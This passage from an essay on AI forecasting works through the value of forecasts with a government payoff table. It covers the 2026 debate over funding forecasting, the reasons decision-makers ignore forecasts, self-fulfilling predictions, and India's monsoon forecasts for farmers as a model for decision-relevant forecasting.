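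Learning only whether AI will be dangerous is worth as much as learning everything. AI has a two-in-three chance of being safe, in which case Proceed averages 80. If it is dangerous, Restrict scores −10. The expected score is (80 + 80 − 10)/3 = 50.

| What the government learns first | What it then chooses | Expected score | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Proceed | 33.3 | |
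| Exactly which future is coming | Restrict if dangerous, otherwise Proceed | 50 | 16.7 |
| Only whether progress will be slow or fast | Proceed either way | 33.3 | 0 |
| Only whether AI will be dangerous | Restrict if dangerous, otherwise Proceed | 50 | 16.7 |

Timing would matter if the payoffs were different. If better safety research raised Prepare's score in the dangerous future from −40 to −30, Prepare would average 25 in the two fast futures, against 20 for Proceed. The government would then choose Proceed if progress was slow and Prepare if it was fast, and its expected score would be (60 + 25 + 25)/3 = 36.7. Without knowing the speed, its best expected score would still be 33.3, so knowing it would be worth 3.3 points. Dates also matter for anything that takes years to build. A government that needs four years to set up testing laboratories can waste money by starting too early,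 or start too late to have them when it needs them.

The value of information also depends on how likely the government already thinks it is that AI is dangerous. If AI is dangerous, knowing this lets the government switch from Proceed to Restrict and lose 10 points instead of 60, which saves 50 points. At a 3% chance of danger, the information is therefore worth 1.5 points, and at 0.38% about 0.2. People who think the danger is unlikely have less reason to pay for research on it, unless they think the losses would be far larger than those in the table.

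Real forecasters make mistakes, which lowers the value of a forecast further. Suppose a forecaster gives a warning in 80% of cases where AI is dangerous and in 20% of cases where it is safe. The government then gets a warning 40% of the time. A warning raises the chance of danger from a third to two-thirds, so the government chooses Restrict and expects 1.7 points. Without a warning, the chance falls to one in nine, so the government chooses Proceed and expects 64.4 points. The weighted average is 39.3 points, a gain of 6.

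If the forecaster's two rates were 60% and 40%, a warning would raise the chance of danger only to 43%, the level at which Proceed and Prepare are equally good. The forecaster would do better than chance, but using the forecasts would not improve this government's expected outcome.

*CruxBench* (2026) applies the value of information to AI models by having them propose "cruxes", questions that will be answered before some later event and whose answers should shift people's beliefs about that event. For a government, even an answer that shifts beliefs a lot is worth nothing if it doesn't move the chance of danger past a break-even probability.

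All these figures also assume that the government makes good use of what it learns. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise defines the value of a piece of information as how much it could reduce expected losses if people used it optimally. A forecast that nobody acts on may therefore have a high calculated value but no practical benefit.

### The argument over funding

In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forecaster who had once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold questioned what forecasting had achieved. He estimated that the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on it, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute. He thought supporters of forecasting, like promoters of cryptocurrency, started with a tool and then looked for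 problems it might solve. He could point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, but to hardly any forecast that had led to a demonstrably better decision.

*Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, a reply on LessWrong, questions the amount. It puts the contribution of Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, at about $50 million over nearly a decade. The higher figure also covers other funders, so this doesn't refute it. The reply compares public forecasting sites to Wikipedia, since tens of thousands of people look things up on them without making forecasts themselves, but it agrees that spending tens of millions more would probably bring a poor return.

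Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It still makes the forecasting grants it considers key through other programmes, including one on advanced AI. In that programme, forecasting projects presumably have to compete for funding with other ways of making AI safer.

Josh Rosenberg gave the fullest defence in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He disclosed a conflict of interest at the start, since he co-founded and runs the Forecasting Research Institute. His most specific public example is the 2022 forecasting tournament. Participants expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's effects didn't depend on those scores. Rosenberg says these results partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and the group's announcement cites the tournament.

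Most of his other public evidence is citations, in places such as the International AI Safety Report and the New York Times, and presentations to bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office. These show that people read the forecasts, but not that anyone decided differently because of them.

Rosenberg says the more important uses are confidential. He says the institute's work has informed research at British and American government agencies and AI companies' policies on dangerous abilities, and that the institute has advised senior US national security officials. A commenter answered that the companies' policies are poor or that companies ignore them, so influencing them is no great success.

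The former Manifold leader offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement. He also asked the institute to estimate how much money was at stake in each decision and how much its forecasts had changed the result. The request is reasonable, and even a rough answer would help. For instance, a forecast with a 5% chance of moving a $100 million grant to a project that does 20% more good would be worth about $1 million.

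Rosenberg himself calls the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI underwhelming, and he wishes he could tell governments which experts to trust. He is also unsure whether forecasting research will have enough impact in future. The critic is right that there are few good public examples of forecasts influencing decisions. But officials rarely publish their reasons for changing their minds, so there would probably be few even if forecasts had influenced many decisions.

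### Why decision-makers ignore forecasts

Forecasters often choose questions that have little to do with any decision. Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), gives the example of someone deciding whether to start a company, who can look up how often new companies succeed, estimate the likely income and compare it with a salary. In one of the first big forecasting tournaments about AI, participants instead predicted how many papers on language processing researchers would post online by 2030, and what share of American GDP would come from software and information services. The answers might improve general understanding, but they seem unlikely to affect a minister's decisions.

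Sempere would rather ask whether a particular safety research programme will succeed, or whether a funder will renew a grant. He admits that these may be worse forecasting questions, because "success" is harder to define than a number of papers and forecasting works best with clear definitions.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, which closed in February 2026, asked for forecasts that are "action-guiding". It gives an example that falls short, in which a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. The election may be very important, but the change has no clear policy implication for most people. The funder preferred forecasts of what would happen under a given policy, or of local events such as hurricanes in a particular region.

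Some forecasts have another purpose. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helps run the yearly survey in which enthusiasts predict benchmark scores and revenue. In a comment under the LessWrong version of the critical post, he wrote that the survey is meant to show whether AI is moving faster than people expected and who predicts it best, rather than to produce predictions directly useful for important decisions. He spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey and thought it only just worth doing.

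Anton Leicht argues in *Powerless Predictions* (2025) that some organisations predict AI's progress in detail and others campaign for laws, but almost nobody turns the predictions into political strategy. He thinks AI safety advocates suffered several defeats as a result. They didn't foresee that commercial uses of AI would change governments' incentives, that AI policy would become partisan, or that the computing power thresholds in their bills would become less precise. Such a list is easy to draw up in hindsight. Most of these developments were also political, while the forecasts Leicht admires are mainly about technology, so better use of those forecasts might not have helped.

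Leicht's remedy is almost the opposite of a robust policy. He wants each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. An organisation that expects AI to take jobs before it causes any disaster would build alliances with trade unions now, so that people trust it when the job losses come. If the job losses don't come, the organisation may become nearly irrelevant. Other organisations would make other bets, so that whatever happened, some organisations would be ready for it. This may be good advice for campaigners, but a government can't easily follow it, because it can't adopt several contradictory laws and keep the one that turns out best.

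*Powerful predictions*, written in response to Leicht, lists cases where AI forecasts have had some influence. It cites three policy documents, from Britain, the EU and the Netherlands, that refer to Epoch AI's research. The research may have helped the EU decide how much computing power makes a model a "systemic risk" under its AI Act. The clearest case of a forecast changing a decision is outside government. In 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had spent years on technical safety research, decided that advanced AI would arrive too soon for that research to succeed, and turned to policy and public communication. Timing mattered because the research needed many years to work.

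Even accurate and relevant forecasts can go unused. One commenter on the critical post had supplied prediction software to more than 150 companies, public agencies and think tanks, and wrote that customers cancelled because too few employees took part or managers didn't use the results, never because the predictions were inaccurate. Acting on an unwelcome forecast could require managers to admit a mistake or give up some control. The commenter has a commercial reason to blame the customers, but could have defended the product without admitting that so many of them got no use from it.

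Experts have their own reasons to avoid giving useful numbers, as Philip Tetlock discussed at a Harvard Kennedy School conference in June (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). A respected expert who gives a number can at best do as well as everyone expects, and may lose status by being wrong. Many experts therefore use phrases like "a distinct possibility", which Tetlock says can mean anything from 20% to 80%. In the payoff table, a 20% chance of danger favours Proceed, 50% favours Prepare and 80% favours Restrict, so a minister who hears this phrase can't tell which policy to choose.

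At the same conference, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said researchers often start from the academic literature when they should start from questions policymakers care about. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary of the US Department of Homeland Security, assumes that bad things will happen and judges success by how much harm is avoided, for example if 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. For an official who thinks this way, a forecast of which preparations would save the most lives is more useful than the probability of a disaster.

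### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can change the outcome it predicts. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and researchers, which may speed up progress, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent.

A forecast can be useful as a shared plan. Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, became one for the chip industry. Chipmakers knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it, and investors and governments could plan around it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

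Warnings about a technology can also speed up its development. Sempere quotes a message from February 2023 in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Sempere suspects that Altman may have meant this to hurt. If Altman's claim is even partly true, years of warnings about AGI helped create two of the companies now trying to build it.

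*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is more critical of people who predict AGI. It argues that utopian and apocalyptic predictions both feed the hype, and that vague dates let promoters present AGI as both inevitable and unpredictable, which justifies further investment whatever happens. This is a better argument against vague predictions than against forecasts, because a forecaster who gives a date and a probability can turn out to be wrong.

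When other people react to a forecast, publishing it can do more harm than good. A government that keeps a forecast to itself can ignore it, so the forecast shouldn't make its decision worse. A public forecast also reaches investors and rival countries. In the original payoff table, knowing whether progress will be fast is worth nothing to the government. If publishing a forecast of fast progress starts a race that raises the chance of danger from 33% to 40%, with the other two futures still equally likely, Proceed remains the best policy. The forecast hasn't improved any decision, but society's expected score has fallen from 33.3 to 24.

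Confidential forecasts avoid some of this harm, but outsiders can't check them or learn whether they were useful. This is also the main difficulty in judging Rosenberg's evidence.

Other forecasts are meant to prompt precautions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they aim for predictive accuracy and recommend neither of their two endings, a race and a slowdown. They also hope to start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. If their warning leads readers to prevent the race, that part of the scenario will look like a mistake.

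Forecasts are hard to score when they influence policy. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI disaster at 40% and another at 5%. The government believes the first and takes precautions that reduce the chance to 10%, and no disaster follows. The first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the second gets 0.0025, where lower is better. The second looks far more accurate, although the first may have been right about the danger and helped prevent it.

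There may be no correct number to publish. Suppose the government takes these precautions only if the published forecast is at least 30%. If forecasters publish 30% or more, the government acts and the true chance becomes 10%. If they publish anything lower, the government does nothing and the true chance stays at 40%.

A government that responds gradually avoids this trap. Suppose each percentage point in the published forecast leads to precautions that lower the true chance by half a point, starting from 40%. A forecast of about 26.7% is then correct, because it reduces the chance by 13.3 points, to 26.7%. But this forecast is correct only if the government takes the precautions. If an official finds it reassuring and cancels them, the chance will be 40%.

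*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, warns that people will stop trusting forecasts that keep turning out wrong because somebody acted on them. It suggests using conditional forecasts, which state what would happen if nobody acted. Sempere points out that nobody can score these once the government has acted. An organiser could protect the scores by keeping all forecasts sealed until the outcome was clear, but then nobody could use them to prevent anything.

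Forecasts about a transformed world are also hard to reward. Sempere gives the example of betting on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. Anyone who bets that it will can win only in a world where the winnings hardly matter, so the betting odds will understate how likely people think that outcome is.

### What useful forecasts have had in common

The strongest evidence that forecasts can improve decisions comes from outside AI. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers a weekly forecast of when the monsoon would reach their area. Crops can fail if farmers plant after the first rain and a dry spell follows. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain how they designed the forecasts around the choice of when to plant.

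The forecasters sent probabilities instead of advice because farmers differ in how much risk they can take. A 30% chance that the first rain is a false start may be too much for a family that lives entirely off its crops, but acceptable if someone in the household has another job. They also predicted local rain weeks ahead, because the public forecasts available to farmers covered either the whole country or only the next few days.

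They then compared their forecasts with what farmers would have expected anyway. In one region, past arrival dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who sees that it hasn't arrived by then should put the chance at 42%. A forecast of 30% would improve on the 9% estimate but mislead a farmer who had already worked out the 42%. At longer ranges, some of the AI weather models did not improve on farmers' expectations, so the team combined two of them with a statistical model of those expectations.

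Aitken and colleagues argue that the best test of such a forecast is whether farmers who understand it change their decisions. Harvests are a poor test because a single season depends heavily on luck, and because a cautious farmer may sensibly buy drought-resistant seed that yields less in a normal year. Earlier research found that farmers change their plans when they receive forecasts of the monsoon's arrival.

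AI policy lacks some of these advantages. The monsoon comes every year, and the team could test its methods on decades of rainfall records. But forecasters can still begin with a choice that somebody is about to make. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* does this for donors choosing between AI safety projects. For each project, it asks whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider will take a publicly documented step that relies on the project's new work and takes effort or carries risk. For a campaign group, the step is a member of parliament signing a public statement. For a group that builds testing tools, it is an AI company or government institute documenting that it used the tools in an official evaluation.

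A donor can compare these probabilities and move money accordingly. But the probabilities measure whether influential people take up the work, not whether it makes AI safer. A signature is probably easier to get than a place in an official evaluation, so the campaign group could get the higher probability without doing more good.

Decision-makers also seem to need analysis alongside a forecast. Rosenberg thinks forecasts work best with detailed reports of the main arguments, ideally from experts who disagree. The software supplier came to a similar view after 20 years. Senior managers think in terms of a few plausible futures, so a 63% probability on a narrow question rarely persuaded them, but they paid attention when the same forecast was part of a wider analysis. The supplier also wanted research on having leaders agree in advance how a forecast would affect their decision. This would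 make it harder for them to dismiss an unwelcome forecast.

A ministry could use the farmers' test. Before seeing a forecast about AI, officials would write down which policy they prefer and what forecast would change their minds. Afterwards, they would record what they chose. One unchanged decision would prove little, since a forecast can be worth having even when it confirms the original plan. But if no forecast had changed a choice after several years, or if officials could never name one that would, the ministry could spend the forecasting budget on something else.
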